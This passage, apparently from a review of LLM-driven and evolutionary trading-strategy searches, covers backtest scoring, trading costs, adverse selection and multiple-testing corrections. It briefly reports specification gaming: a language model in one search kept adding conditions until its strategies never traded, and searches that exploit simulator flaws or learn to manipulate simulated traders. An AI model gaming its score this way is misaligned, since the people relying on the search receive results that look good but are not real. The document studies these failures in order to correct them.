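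MOO3 also beat buy-and-hold, with a median total return of 41.7% when selecting by total return, compared with 11.4%. The means were closer, at 61.3% and 41.1%, because one buy-and-hold position gained 1,753%. Long and colleagues could not compare risk because buy-and-hold makes only one trade and their risk measure needs at least two.

### AlgoEvolve and the strategy that never trades

By contrast, Sharma and Shroff moved away from separate objectives in *AlgoEvolve* after preliminary Pareto trials in which the search settled on strategies that did not trade, since a strategy that never trades satisfies any limit on risk.

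A strategy that never trades has no drawdown and no volatility, so only a strategy that makes money with no measured risk can dominate it. It therefore almost always stays in the first front. NSGA-II would also give it an infinite crowding distance, because it has the lowest risk in the population. Copies of it don't dominate one another, so they can all survive as long as the first front has room.

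Sharma and Shroff replaced the Pareto trials with a composite score:

S = α × return + (1 − α) × consistency

The paper sets α to 0.7, which gives return a weight of 0.7 and consistency a weight of 0.3. Consistency is the fraction of the day's five stocks on which the strategy beats the median market performance. The paper doesn't specify how it scales return. If a 2% gain counts as 0.02, beating the median on one more stock adds 0.06 to the score, as much as an extra 8.6 percentage points of return. The score can still reward inactivity, because when the median return is negative, a strategy that stays out of the market beats it on every stock.

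The new score did not end the problem. In the version without the outer loop that evolves prompts, the search returned exactly 0% from generation 5 to generation 12. The language model kept adding conditions meant to make its strategies more robust, until they never traded. Sharma and Shroff credit the outer loop with reducing these failures. Requiring a minimum number of trades would be simpler, and a Pareto search can do that too. Deb and colleagues include a version of dominance that handles such constraints, so the failed trials are weak evidence against keeping objectives separate.

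*AlgoEvolve* trades shares on a simulated platform with five-minute prices. It closes each position after 50 minutes and pays 0.1% in costs. Its Sharpe ratio was 5.60 over 30 days, as discussed earlier, and 5.08 on a 20-day benchmark, where the version without the outer loop scored 5.71. The outer loop roughly tripled the average daily return, from 0.10% to 0.30%, but also tripled volatility. Trading the simpler version at three times the size would have had about the same effect.

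The standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio over 20 days is about 3.5, so these results can't show which version is better. Sharma and Shroff do not correct any of the results for the number of strategies or prompts tried.

### Luck on the front

A Pareto front shows the trade-off between objectives in the backtest, but every strategy on it was selected for beating others on the same data. A ranking by profit would select the strategy at the high-return end from the same candidates, so luck inflates its return just as much. Luck also inflates results in the middle of the front, where a strategy may have the best score of all N candidates on some weighted sum of return and risk.

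Worthless strategies can also reach the front by luck. If 1,000 of them have independent random scores on two objectives, about 7 will be on the front on average, and with three objectives about 29 will be. Return and drawdown are not independent, because a lucky run improves both, so a front based on those two would usually be smaller.

The apparent trade-off between two strategies may not be real. If A's true return is 11% instead of 20%, B dominates it, and A's larger drawdown brings no extra return. *Mind the Gap* (2022), a study of how to evaluate machine-learning models on several objectives, discusses this shift between selection data and test data. It also warns that a solution can satisfy a constraint on the selection data but violate it on the test data. A strategy selected for a drawdown below 25% may therefore exceed that limit later.

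*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) is more encouraging. It proves that a front computed from sample data can approximate all the truly optimal solutions. But the proof relies on bounds on how far each objective's measured value can be from its true value. For a Sharpe ratio measured over five years, that gap is often as large as the differences the search is meant to detect. The result also doesn't imply that every strategy on the measured front is good.

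Strategies with hidden crash risk can distort a front even more than lucky ones can. The crash-free record described earlier gained about 12.7% a year with a drawdown under 2%. If it were added to the table, it would dominate B, C and D, leaving only itself and A on the front.

Testing the whole front on new data and keeping the best performer is another round of selection. If the front contains 29 worthless strategies whose returns on the new data are independent, the best of them should have a Sharpe ratio of about 2 over one year of that data.

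## Putting trading costs and adverse selection into the simulated profit

Composite scores and Pareto searches change how a search evaluates its backtests. Another approach keeps profit as the objective and changes the backtest to subtract all the costs of real trading. On this view, a strategy that trades too often needs no separate penalty, because its costs would already exceed its gains.

Realistic costs matter most for strategies that trade often and earn little on each trade, because a small error in the simulator can make a losing strategy look profitable. Even with realistic costs, the search can select a strategy that profited by luck, or one that would fail in a crash that the data don't include.

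### Spread, slippage and market impact

Exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, which lists limit orders. A limit order offers to trade at a stated price or better and rests in the book until another trader accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best prices in the book.

Suppose the highest price any buyer offers (the bid) is $99.99 and the lowest any seller will accept (the ask) is $100.01. The spread is the 2-cent gap between them, and the mid-price is $100.00. A trader who buys and immediately sells using market orders loses 2 cents a share, plus fees.

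Slippage is the difference between a trade's expected price and its actual price. If the order book has only 300 shares for sale at $100.01 and the next 200 at $100.02, a market order to buy 500 shares fills at an average of $100.014. Delays also cause slippage, because the price can move before the order arrives.

Market impact is the price change that a trader's own orders cause. A widely used rule makes it proportional to the square root of the order's size relative to the market's volume. Kvasiuk and colleagues use a version calibrated to Bitcoin contracts on the exchange Hyperliquid. For a single trade of Q dollars in a market that trades V dollars a day, their formula gives

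Impact cost = 0.015 × Q × √(Q/V)

With V at $2 billion, a $25,000 trade moves the price by about 0.005% and costs $1.33. A $100,000 trade moves it by about 0.011% and costs $10.61. Quadrupling the trade doubles the price move and multiplies the cost by eight. Two-thirds of the move is temporary and takes 15 minutes to halve. The rest is permanent, so each purchase in a series costs more than the one before.

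This rule limits the tendency of a profit-maximising search to choose ever larger positions. If a strategy earns F before impact and pays I in impact costs, multiplying all its trades by k gives

Profit(k) = kF − k^1.5 × I

Profit is highest when √k = 2F/(3I), where impact takes up two-thirds of the earnings. The result is very sensitive to the impact estimate. Suppose a strategy at its best size earns $3 million before impact and the simulator deducts $2 million for impact, leaving a profit of $1 million. If true impact is twice as large, the strategy loses $1 million.

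### Adverse selection and the markout

Adverse selection affects resting orders. Suppose a strategy has a buy order at $99.99 while the mid-price is $100.00. If the order fills, the strategy buys a share for 1 cent less than the mid-price. But sellers are more likely to fill the order when the price is about to fall, partly because some of them know more than the buyer. If the mid-price then falls by an average of 2 cents, the share is worth $99.98 on average, and the strategy loses an average of 1 cent per fill.

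A simulator that fills orders at random, regardless of what the price does next, leaves out this fall. Over 10,000 one-share fills, it records a profit of $100 when the strategy would really have lost $100. Every extra fill raises the score, so the search favors quoting all the time, which would lose the most money in a real market.

A simulator can make a similar mistake with real price data. Orders at the same price wait in a queue, and the oldest fills first. Suppose the market price reaches a strategy's buy price 100 times. In 60 cases it bounces back and a fill earns 2 cents, while in 40 it keeps falling and a fill loses 2 cents. If the simulator fills every order, the strategy makes 40 cents. But orders near the back of the queue might fill in all of the falls and only half of the bounces, and the strategy would then lose 20 cents.

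The markout measures how good a fill was after a short delay. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

Markout of a purchase = mid-price after the delay − price paid

Markout of a sale = price received − mid-price after the delay

In the example, the markout is $99.98 − $99.99, or −1 cent. This equals the 1-cent advantage at the time of the fill minus the 2-cent drop that followed.

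Cheridito and Weiss measured markouts after 30 seconds in three simulated markets, using a fixed rule that split 20 lots (the smallest tradable units) equally between the best bid and the best ask. When all the other traders ordered at random, the average markout was 0.45 ticks (a tick is the smallest possible price change). It fell to 0.26 when they added traders who react to imbalances between the buy and sell orders in the book, and to −0.06 when they added a second group who follow longer-lasting imbalances. A search that used only the first market would therefore overrate this rule. Quoting one tick further from the mid-price still gave an average markout of 0.59 ticks in the third market, but such orders fill less often.

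If a simulator's fills are too favourable, a designer can add a penalty to the score:

Score = simulated profit − c × number of shares filled

Here c is the average markout in the simulator minus the average markout on real fills. In the example, c is 1 − (−1) = 2 cents, so subtracting it for each of the 10,000 fills changes the simulated profit from $100 to the correct −$100. Estimating c requires records of real trades by a similar strategy, and the estimate may not hold for a new strategy that quotes at different times.

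A simulator that models fills realistically and values positions at later prices already includes the markout in its profit. Subtracting the markout separately would count the same loss twice.

### Evolving Bitcoin strategies on profit after costs

Kvasiuk and colleagues scored their trading programs on profit after a 0.015% fee and the impact cost. They rejected the Sharpe ratio for two reasons. First, a strategy can raise its Sharpe ratio by trading only on its highest-confidence signals or by not trading in noisy periods, so the search would favour strategies that trade too little. The *AlgoEvolve* search that settled on not trading at all suggests this danger is real. Second, they argue that the impact cost already discourages risk.

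The second reason is weaker because impact costs depend on the size and timing of trades, whereas much of a strategy's risk comes from the positions it holds. A strategy that slowly builds a dangerous position incurs little impact cost.

In their simulator, a strategy places one limit order a minute. A buy order fills completely at its limit price if the lowest price in that minute is below the limit, and a sell order fills if the highest price is above it. This rule captures some adverse selection, because a buy order fills only when the price drops through its limit. The simulator then values the purchase at the next mid-price, so the profit it records in the first minute, before costs, is the one-minute markout.

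In the run that could change only how orders were placed, the best program estimated the chance of a fill and the expected gain at each distance from the mid-price, and subtracted a penalty for adverse selection. It also quoted further from the mid-price when prices had moved against it more often after fills. The fitness function contained no markout penalty, so maximising profit was enough to produce this behaviour.

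The table gives results per day because the validation period, on which the search selected programs, lasted 366 days and the test period lasted 283.

| What the search could change | Validation profit per day | Test profit per day | Share kept | Test Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting strategy) | $226 | $165 | 73% | 3.82 |
| Target position | $1,456 | $958 | 66% | 4.45 |
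| Order placement | $6,115 | $4,258 | 70% | 5.12 |
| Both | $2,658 | $1,671 | 63% | 5.11 |
| Both, plus the price forecast | $5,067 | $2,559 | 51% | 5.65 |

Kvasiuk and colleagues say the last run kept 39% of its validation profit in the test period, but it kept 51% of its daily profit. The starting strategy kept only 73%, so part of the decline probably reflects a less profitable market in 2025. The order-placement run kept almost as much as the starting strategy, which suggests it overfit little to the validation year.

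Much of the extra profit comes from trading more. In validation, the order-placement program traded 20 times as much as the starting strategy. To separate the effect of higher volume from that of better trading, Kvasiuk and colleagues used the formula for Profit(k) to scale the starting strategy to each evolved program's trading volume. In the test period, the evolved programs made 1.2 to 2.9 times the profit of the scaled-up strategy.

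However, by the same formula, the starting strategy's best size is about 17 times the original, not the size that matches the volume. At that best size, it would make about $550,000 in validation, slightly more than the $533,000 from the target-position run, though the formula ignores the simulator's limits on order size. Kvasiuk and colleagues accept that the target-position run's validation gain came mostly from larger positions.

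Their p-hacking test, the comparison with a noise-only search described earlier, assumes 335 trials, but the last run evaluated 743 programs. Correcting the number of trials matters little, since it raises the best profit expected from luck by about $4,000.

They also tracked the test profit of the leading program at each point in the search. It rose more than fifteenfold, although one early leader lost money on the test data. They argue that test profit would have stayed flat or fallen if the search had been fitting only noise. The rise is useful evidence of an edge in the simulator, but larger positions would also raise test profit for any strategy that already had an edge.

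The results also depend on chance in the search. In a separate experiment, Kvasiuk and colleagues asked the coding agent Claude Code to improve the same strategy, and it raised test profit by 627%. A second attempt, with a slightly different prompt, raised it by 44%.

Another run supports scoring on profit instead of a proxy for it. It evolved only the price forecast, using a composite of three measures of forecast accuracy. The best forecast explained twice as much of the variation in test returns as the original forecast. But when it replaced the original in the unchanged trading rules, test profit fell from $46,800 to $27,800, because the rules' settings suited the scale of the original forecast.

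With the settings retuned for each forecast, the new one made $160,000 and the old one $103,000. Both had a Sharpe ratio of 4.15, but the new forecast's maximum drawdown was five times as large. The better forecast therefore led to more profit only after retuning, and it did not improve the return for the risk taken.

### Overfitting to the simulator

Kvasiuk and colleagues concede that their results don't transfer directly to live trading because their validation and test periods share the same backtest logic. This problem is separate from look-ahead leakage, where a strategy uses information from the future, because a simulator without leakage can still allow trades that would be impossible in a live market.

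Kvasiuk and colleagues' price data may let the simulator record profits that nobody could have made. The data combine several exchanges, so the lowest price in a minute may come from an exchange where the strategy has no order. Suppose Bitcoin trades at $100,000 on one exchange and briefly at $99,980 on another. A buy order at $99,990 on the first exchange would not fill, but the simulator would fill it. If it then valued the purchase at $100,000, it would record a false $10 profit. Kvasiuk and colleagues suspect that the combined data also contain artificial patterns that made their forecasts look unusually accurate.

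The strategies have little margin for such errors. In the test period, the last run made $724,000 by trading $3.6 billion, or about 0.02% of the amount traded. If real fills were an average of $20 worse on a $100,000 Bitcoin, the profit would disappear.

The impact model also lets a strategy profit from its own price impact. Suppose a strategy buys $100,000 of Bitcoin in 1,000 orders of $100, one a minute, and then sells everything in one order. Under the square-root rule, the 1,000 small purchases together push the price up far more than the single sale pushes it down, so the simulated sale takes place well above the market price. The total impact cost is about −$55, a gain that more than covers the $30 in fees. A search that maximises profit would favour strategies that exploit this flaw. The evolved programs show no sign of doing so, since they tended to place fewer, larger orders and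 their reported impact costs were positive.

One check would be to rerun the finished programs in a harsher simulator that the search never used. It could take prices from a single exchange, for example, or remove some of the fills that preceded favourable price moves. A program that had exploited the original simulator's assumptions should lose a larger share of its profit than the starting strategy does.

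Simulators in which other traders respond to the strategy avoid some of these problems, but Mizuta and Byrd found that the strategy can learn to manipulate those traders.

### Dampening the profit from held inventory

Market makers continually offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the spread when both orders fill. Often only one does, which leaves them with inventory that gains or loses value as the price moves. A reinforcement-learning program rewarded for profit may therefore learn to bet on price trends instead of earning the spread.

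To prevent this, Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward. They started with ordinary profit in each step:

Profit = gain from fills relative to the mid-price + inventory × change in mid-price

They then tested two ways of reducing the second term:

Symmetric reward = profit − η × inventory × change in mid-price

Asymmetric reward = profit − max(0, η × inventory × change in mid-price)

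The constant η sets the strength of the reduction and is 0.6 in the main comparison. Suppose the program holds 1,000 shares and the price rises by 2 pence, for a gain of £20. At that value of η, both rewards count only £8 of the gain. If the price falls by 2 pence instead, the symmetric reward counts £8 of the £20 loss, but the asymmetric reward counts all of it.

Spooner and Savani trained the program on reconstructed 2010 order books for ten European shares, then tested it on 40 later days. The simulator estimated each order's place in the queue. The table shows average daily profit and its standard deviation for four of the shares, in units of 10,000 times each share's average spread.

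| Share | Ordinary profit as reward | Asymmetric reward |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | −12.5 ± 155.3 | 13.9 ± 10.6 |
| Vodafone | 6.7 ± 37.3 | 9.6 ± 6.9 |
| Santander | 39.6 ± 255.7 | 5.8 ± 13.2 |
| ING | −11.0 ± 343.3 | −6.7 ± 68.8 |

The asymmetric reward reduced the standard deviation of profit on all ten shares and raised average profit on five. Profit divided by its standard deviation improved on seven. The symmetric reward made the program's results more erratic on most shares, perhaps because it also leaves out part of the loss from holding a bad position.

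A final version combined the asymmetric reward with a better description of the market. It held an average position of 104 HSBC shares, compared with 2,678 for a simple rule that always quoted at a fixed distance from the mid-price. It still lost money on two of the ten stocks. The simulation assumed that its orders did not move the market, which Spooner and Savani consider reasonable because the orders were small. They left the effects of fees and delays to later work.

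### Penalties on inventory and penalties on adverse selection

The asymmetric reward works much like a penalty on inventory. In the example with 1,000 shares, if the price is equally likely to rise or fall by 2 pence, the program's true expected gain is zero but its expected reward is −£6. Holding twice as many shares doubles the penalty.

Other market-making studies penalise inventory directly. Cheridito and Weiss subtract an amount proportional to the number of lots held, and report that this makes profits steadier but lowers their average. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026), in *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, subtract an amount proportional to the square of the inventory, so doubling the position quadruples the penalty. They also value each market maker's shares at the price other traders are offering, not at the mid-price, so that the market maker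 can't inflate the value of its shares with its own quotes.

None of these rewards has a separate penalty for adverse selection, which is a different problem from inventory risk. Suppose a trader's buy orders fill just before the price falls, and she sells each share 30 seconds later at the new mid-price. She holds almost no inventory, so an inventory penalty barely lowers her reward, but she loses 1 cent a share, as in the earlier example. Another trader might buy at fair prices and hold 10,000 shares all day. Her average markout is zero, but she receives a large inventory penalty because a sudden fall in price could cost her a lot.

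Adverse selection is a cost, so a realistic simulator should produce it without a separate term in the fitness function. An inventory penalty belongs in the fitness function because it reflects how much risk the owner is willing to take, which no simulator can determine. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (Fernández Vicente, 2025) explores this choice of risk level by training market makers with inventory coefficients from 0 to 100, and also by keeping the objectives separate and producing a Pareto front.

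Rewards like these penalise adverse selection only as much as it occurs in the simulated market, which depends on who else is trading. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin varied the share of orders that came from informed traders, who know the asset's true value. In their calmer market, four types of market maker made a combined average loss of 1.18 when 1% of orders were informed, and a profit of 14.92 when 90% were. When few traders are informed, the price can drift far from the true value and then correct suddenly, leaving market makers with inventory that has lost value. With many informed traders, the price stays close to the true value, so these losses are smaller.

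The pattern was much less regular in a more volatile market, where combined profit was 11.47 with 95% informed trading, 2.69 with 99% and 12.82 with 100%. In an earlier model by Barucci and colleagues (2025), market makers instead did worse as the share of informed traders rose. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin attribute the difference to how prices form. In the earlier model, the market maker quotes around a price set outside the market, so informed trading can't make that price more accurate. The choice of simulator therefore affects whether more informed trading raises or lowers a strategy's score.

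## Correcting for the number of strategies tried, after the search

Even with a perfectly realistic simulator, the best of many strategies may just be the luckiest. Another approach is to leave the search unchanged and adjust the best strategy's result afterwards for the number of strategies tried.

Nobody can detect the luck that comes from trying many strategies by examining one backtest. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares it to a newsletter scam. A swindler tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. He then writes only to the people who received the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. If he starts with 10,240 people, after ten weeks ten of them have seen only correct predictions. Those ten can't detect the scam from their own letters, because the evidence is in the letters sent to the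 other 10,230.

*A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) argues that researchers must disclose the results they discarded. Without them, no one can estimate the probability that the best result is false.

### White's Reality Check

White's test estimates how far the best strategy would beat a benchmark, such as buy-and-hold, if none of the strategies were really better. It has four steps.

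1. For each strategy k, calculate the average daily lead over the benchmark, d̄ₖ, across the n days of data. Multiply each by √n and call the largest result L.
2. Build an artificial history of n days by joining randomly chosen runs of consecutive days from the real one. Use the same days for every strategy, which preserves the correlations between them.
3. Calculate each strategy's average lead in the artificial history, d̄ₖ*, and subtract its real lead. The largest value of √n × (d̄ₖ* − d̄ₖ) is L*.
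4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of L* values that exceed L.

The subtraction in step 3 makes every strategy equal to the benchmark on average, so L* shows how large a lead luck alone can produce.

White applied the Reality Check to forecasts of the S&P 500 index. He took 29 technical indicators, built a forecasting model from every set of three, and compared the resulting 3,654 models over 758 days. The best model predicted the market's direction correctly on 54.7% of days, against 50.8% for a forecast based on the average past return. If the best model had been the only one tested, its p-value would have been 0.0036. The Reality Check gave a p-value of 0.204, which is not significant.

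The test allows for the heavy overlap among the models. If all 3,654 had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have reached a p-value of 0.0036 by luck. About 63 independent tests would give the corrected value of 0.204, so the models here amounted to far fewer than 3,654 separate trials.

A researcher can run the test after the search, using the daily returns of every strategy. She can also update it during the search by storing only the highest L so far, the highest L* in each artificial history and the settings that generated those histories. With 500 histories, she stores 501 results plus the settings. White points out that this lets researchers in different places continue one search without revealing their strategies to each other. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998) uses the method to evaluate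 simple technical trading rules.

The Reality Check can be too strict when a search has tried many bad strategies. Step 3 treats a strategy that lost heavily as if it were as good as the benchmark, which raises the lead the winner needs. Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement, the test for superior predictive ability, divides each lead by its standard error so that erratic strategies don't dominate the maximum. It also stops raising strategies to the benchmark's level if they are more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors below it, where n is the number of days. For White's 758 days, the cut-off is about 1.9 standard errors.

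Suppose a search tries 10 strategies that are as good as the benchmark and 990 that are far worse, all independent. To be significant at the 5% level, the best strategy must beat the benchmark by about 3.9 standard errors under the Reality Check, but by about 2.6 under Hansen's test. The difference matters for evolutionary searches, whose early generations may consist mostly of bad candidates.

Both tests can also be too lenient with an evolutionary search, because they treat the list of candidates as fixed. The search would have bred different candidates to suit a different price history. The tests don't repeat this adaptation on their artificial histories, so they understate how well the best candidate could do by luck. A stricter test would rerun the whole search on each artificial history, but this would often take too much computation.

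### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) needs fewer records than the Reality Check. It uses the winner's returns, the number of trials and the spread of their Sharpe ratios. Bailey and López de Prado designed it to correct for returns that are not normally distributed as well as for selection. The formula is

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ SR + (γ₄ − 1) SR²/4) )

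SR₀ = σ_SR × K(N)

Φ is the normal distribution function, SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (not annualised), and T is the number of periods. SR₀ is the luck threshold, the highest Sharpe ratio expected from N worthless trials whose ratios have a standard deviation of σ_SR. γ₃ is the skewness of the winner's returns, and γ₄ is their kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. If SR is above SR₀, negative skewness or frequent extreme returns lower the DSR.

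Gencay's 102-trial search, described earlier, shows how the formula works. The language model proposed 100 strategies for 453 large US shares, 99 of them valid, and a few reference strategies brought the total to 102. The best strategy ranked shares every month by recent price moves and trading volume, and bet on reversals. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 1.69, above the luck threshold of 1.21.

The lead of 0.48 is 0.48/√252, or about 0.030, per day. Five years contain about 1,258 trading days, so the numerator is 0.030 × √1257, or about 1.07. For daily returns the denominator is usually close to 1, so the DSR is about Φ(1.07), or 0.86. Gencay required 0.95, and this strategy would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.95 to reach it.

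The same returns would have passed easily if they had come from a single strategy specified in advance, because with N = 1 the luck threshold is zero and the DSR would exceed 0.999. Similarly, the Sharpe ratio of 1.15 in Gencay's results for buying and holding the shares gives a value of 0.99 when treated as a benchmark chosen in advance, but 0.45 when tested against the threshold set by the agent's 102 trials.

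The result therefore depends heavily on how the researcher counts trials. Gencay's 102 trials included near-duplicates, and the agent's candidates used only 22 distinct combinations of features. With N = 22 and the same spread, the threshold would fall to about 0.93 and the DSR would rise to just over 0.95, enough to pass. Gencay acknowledges that the formula treats trials as interchangeable draws, and that counting duplicates in full makes the test stricter for the agent.

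A count can also be too low because it leaves out strategies tried before the ledger began. Gencay tested his own set of weekly rules for trading gold and counted it as one trial. It scored 0.85 on data from 2007 to 2016, then lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, while holding gold returned 257%. If he had adjusted the rules while looking at the earlier prices, the true count was higher than one and the score was too high.

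The DSR is also stricter than it may appear, because it estimates the probability that the winner's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the luck threshold rather than zero. A strategy with a true ratio of 1.0 would be valuable but falls below a threshold of 1.21. A DSR of 0.86 therefore doesn't mean there is a 14% chance that the strategy is worthless. If the scores of 102 independent worthless strategies had the spread in Gencay's ledger, the best would reach 1.69 only about 2% of the time. Gencay concludes that none of the agent's discoveries is distinguishable from luck, but the in-sample evidence against pure luck was fairly strong for this one.

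### The probability of backtest overfitting

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) estimates how often the in-sample winner would rank in the bottom half of the candidates on other data. As Gencay describes the calculation, the researcher divides the search period into 16 equal blocks and considers every way of choosing eight of them, which gives 12,870 splits. For each split, she finds the best candidate on the chosen eight blocks and its relative rank ω on the other eight, where ω is near 0 for the worst and near 1 for the best. She then calculates

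λ = ln( ω / (1 − ω) )

The PBO is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less, meaning that the winner ranked no better than the median.

The table shows a smaller example, with the profits of three strategies in four blocks.

| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | −3 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −3 | −3 | 4 | 4 |

There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks. On blocks 1 and 2, A wins with a profit of 8, but it comes last on blocks 3 and 4 with a loss of 6. C wins on blocks 3 and 4 but comes last on blocks 1 and 2. In each of the other four splits, B wins on both halves. The winner on the chosen blocks therefore comes last on the rest in two of the six splits, so the PBO is 2/6, or 0.33. If all the candidates were equally worthless, the PBO would average about 0.5.

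In one of Gencay's experiments, the PBO was a useful warning. A search over 39 exchange-traded funds, which hold assets such as shares, bonds and gold, had a PBO of 0.80 on data from 2007 to 2016. The agent's best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37 in that period and −0.23 over the next nine years.

But the PBO was only 0.01 for the 102-trial search, whose winner had a Sharpe ratio of just 0.18 over the next four years. Gencay explains that most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner kept its high rank even as its edge disappeared. The PBO measures rank, so it can be low when the best candidate is barely profitable or loses money.

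The calculation also assumes that the blocks resemble the future, and it requires every candidate's returns on the same dates. In an evolutionary search, later candidates descend from ones that did well over the whole search period, so neither half of a split is truly unseen. This tends to make the PBO too low.

### Haircuts and fixed thresholds

Many analysts cut a backtest's Sharpe ratio in half. Ang (2016), in *Backtesting (Digest Summary)*, describes a more careful method by Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu. It converts the Sharpe ratio to a p-value, adjusts the p-value for the number of tests, and converts it back to a Sharpe ratio. This "haircut Sharpe ratio" is the ratio that would be equally convincing if it came from a single test.

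The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. The table applies it to three Sharpe ratios from five years of data, assuming 102 tests.

| Sharpe ratio | t-statistic | Haircut Sharpe ratio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 88% |
| 1.69 | 3.8 | 1.08 | 36% |
| 2.50 | 5.6 | 2.11 | 15% |

A flat 50% cut is therefore too small for the weakest of these strategies and too large for the strongest. Gencay's winner, in the middle row, has an adjusted p-value of 0.016, so it would count as significant here despite failing the DSR test.

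Harvey and Liu's method can also set a minimum profit. With 60 months of data and a monthly volatility of 4%, a single strategy needs an average return of about 1.0% a month to be significant at the 5% level. After a Bonferroni correction for 102 tests, it needs about 1.8%. As Ang notes, the researcher usually has to assume the number of tests, because nobody knows how many were run.

A fixed threshold avoids that guess. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014) argued in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* that a t-statistic of 2 is too low for a new factor after researchers have tried hundreds of them. A factor is a characteristic that is supposed to explain differences in returns between assets. In the NBER working paper *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao (2026) derive a lower bound for valid thresholds without assuming a total number of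 tests, and recommend a t-statistic of at least 3.0.

*Beyond Prompting* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that searches for factors and requires an absolute t-statistic above 3.0 to account for thousands of implicit tests. The paper claims that this ensures the factors are genuine. But on average, about 2.7 of every 1,000 independent worthless candidates would pass, and so would Gencay's winner, with a t of 3.8. A threshold of 3.0 is therefore only a minimum for a large search. To keep the chance of any false pass at 5%, a one-sided test needs a threshold of about 3.9 for 1,000 independent candidates and 4.4 for 10,000.

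*Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* (2022) argues that raising the t-statistic threshold may be hard to justify from the data. If 1,000 factors are all false, about 50 will pass the usual threshold of 1.96 by luck. But if 1,000 factors pass and 50 of those are false, only 5% of the discoveries are wrong, and the usual threshold works well. The share of false discoveries therefore depends on how many candidates are good, as well as on how many were tested.

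The local false discovery rate, which Harvey and colleagues also recommend, takes this into account. It is the probability that a candidate is worthless given its particular t-statistic. Suppose the t-statistics of genuine candidates average 3, with a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of all candidates are genuine, a candidate with a t-statistic of exactly 3 has a 9% chance of being worthless. If only 1% are genuine, the chance is 52%. A program that generates strategies almost at random is probably closer to the second case, so the same t-statistic from such a program is weaker evidence that a strategy is genuine.

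The methods need different records and make different assumptions.

| Method | Records needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Check and Hansen's test | Returns of every strategy, or running maxima for the Reality Check | The list of strategies doesn't depend on the data |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | Winner's returns, and the number and spread of trial Sharpe ratios | Trials are independent and interchangeable |
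| Probability of backtest overfitting | Returns of every strategy on the same dates | Other periods resemble the blocks |
| Haircut Sharpe ratio | Winner's Sharpe ratio, length of record and number of tests | The number of tests is known |
| Fixed threshold of 3.0 | Winner's t-statistic | The search is not too large |

### Look-ahead leakage

All of these corrections assume that the backtest used only information available at the time, so they don't protect against look-ahead leakage. Gencay tested an extreme case by planting a strategy that used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 on the search data and a DSR of 1.00. Testing it on later data didn't expose the problem either, because the leak was still present, and the Sharpe ratio rose to 51.5.

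Anyone would be suspicious of a ratio of 34.7, but leaks that inflate the ratio less are harder to notice. For example, a backtest might use the day's closing price to decide on a trade and then assume the trade took place at that day's opening price. If such an error raised a worthless strategy's Sharpe ratio from 0 to 2, the strategy would pass the DSR test in Gencay's 102-trial search.

Gencay's system tries to prevent leaks of future data instead of detecting them afterwards. The language model can't write code and can only build strategies from a list of approved features, such as the past year's price change, none of which use future data. The simulator calculates signals from prices up to the end of one day and takes positions the next. The system can use external data, such as news, only after a publication delay. Gencay considers a prompt telling the model to avoid look-ahead bias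 a weak safeguard, because the model can still use future data if the system makes them available.

The menu of strategies can't prevent every leak of future information into the test. Gencay's share data start from a recent list of large companies, so they leave out most companies that failed or left the market earlier. He argues that this survivorship bias inflates the returns of active strategies and therefore makes his rejections more convincing. That is plausible for strategies that only buy. But the bias also inflates the returns of buy-and-hold and lowers those of strategies that bet against shares, so its effect on strategies that do both is unclear.

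GPT-4.1's training data may also have included information about which kinds of strategies did well in the years used for the search or the later test, and a restricted menu wouldn't stop the model from choosing them.

Gencay's study is also a preprint by a single researcher. He has published the statistical code and the full record of each search, so others can check the calculations, but the full platform is available only on request.

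### How many years of data a real edge needs

A test strict enough to reject lucky strategies will also reject many good ones. The t-statistic is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years of data, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of data to reach an expected t of 2 ((2/0.6)² ≈ 11).

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years for an expected t of 2 | Years for an expected t of 3 |
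|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 9 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2.3 |

These periods give only even odds of success, because the measured ratio is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. The strategy with a ratio of 0.6 would need about 22 years for an 80% chance of reaching a t of 2. Over a four-year test, like Gencay's for US shares, it would reach a t of 2 only about one time in five.

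Some of Gencay's rejections may therefore be mistakes. He repeated a smaller version of the search five times, with 18 trials each, and the winner of every run came from the same family of strategies. All five winners made money over the next four years, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but their DSRs were only 0.15 to 0.29. Buying and holding the shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 in the same period, so the winners may have had a real edge, or they may have profited mainly from a rising market.

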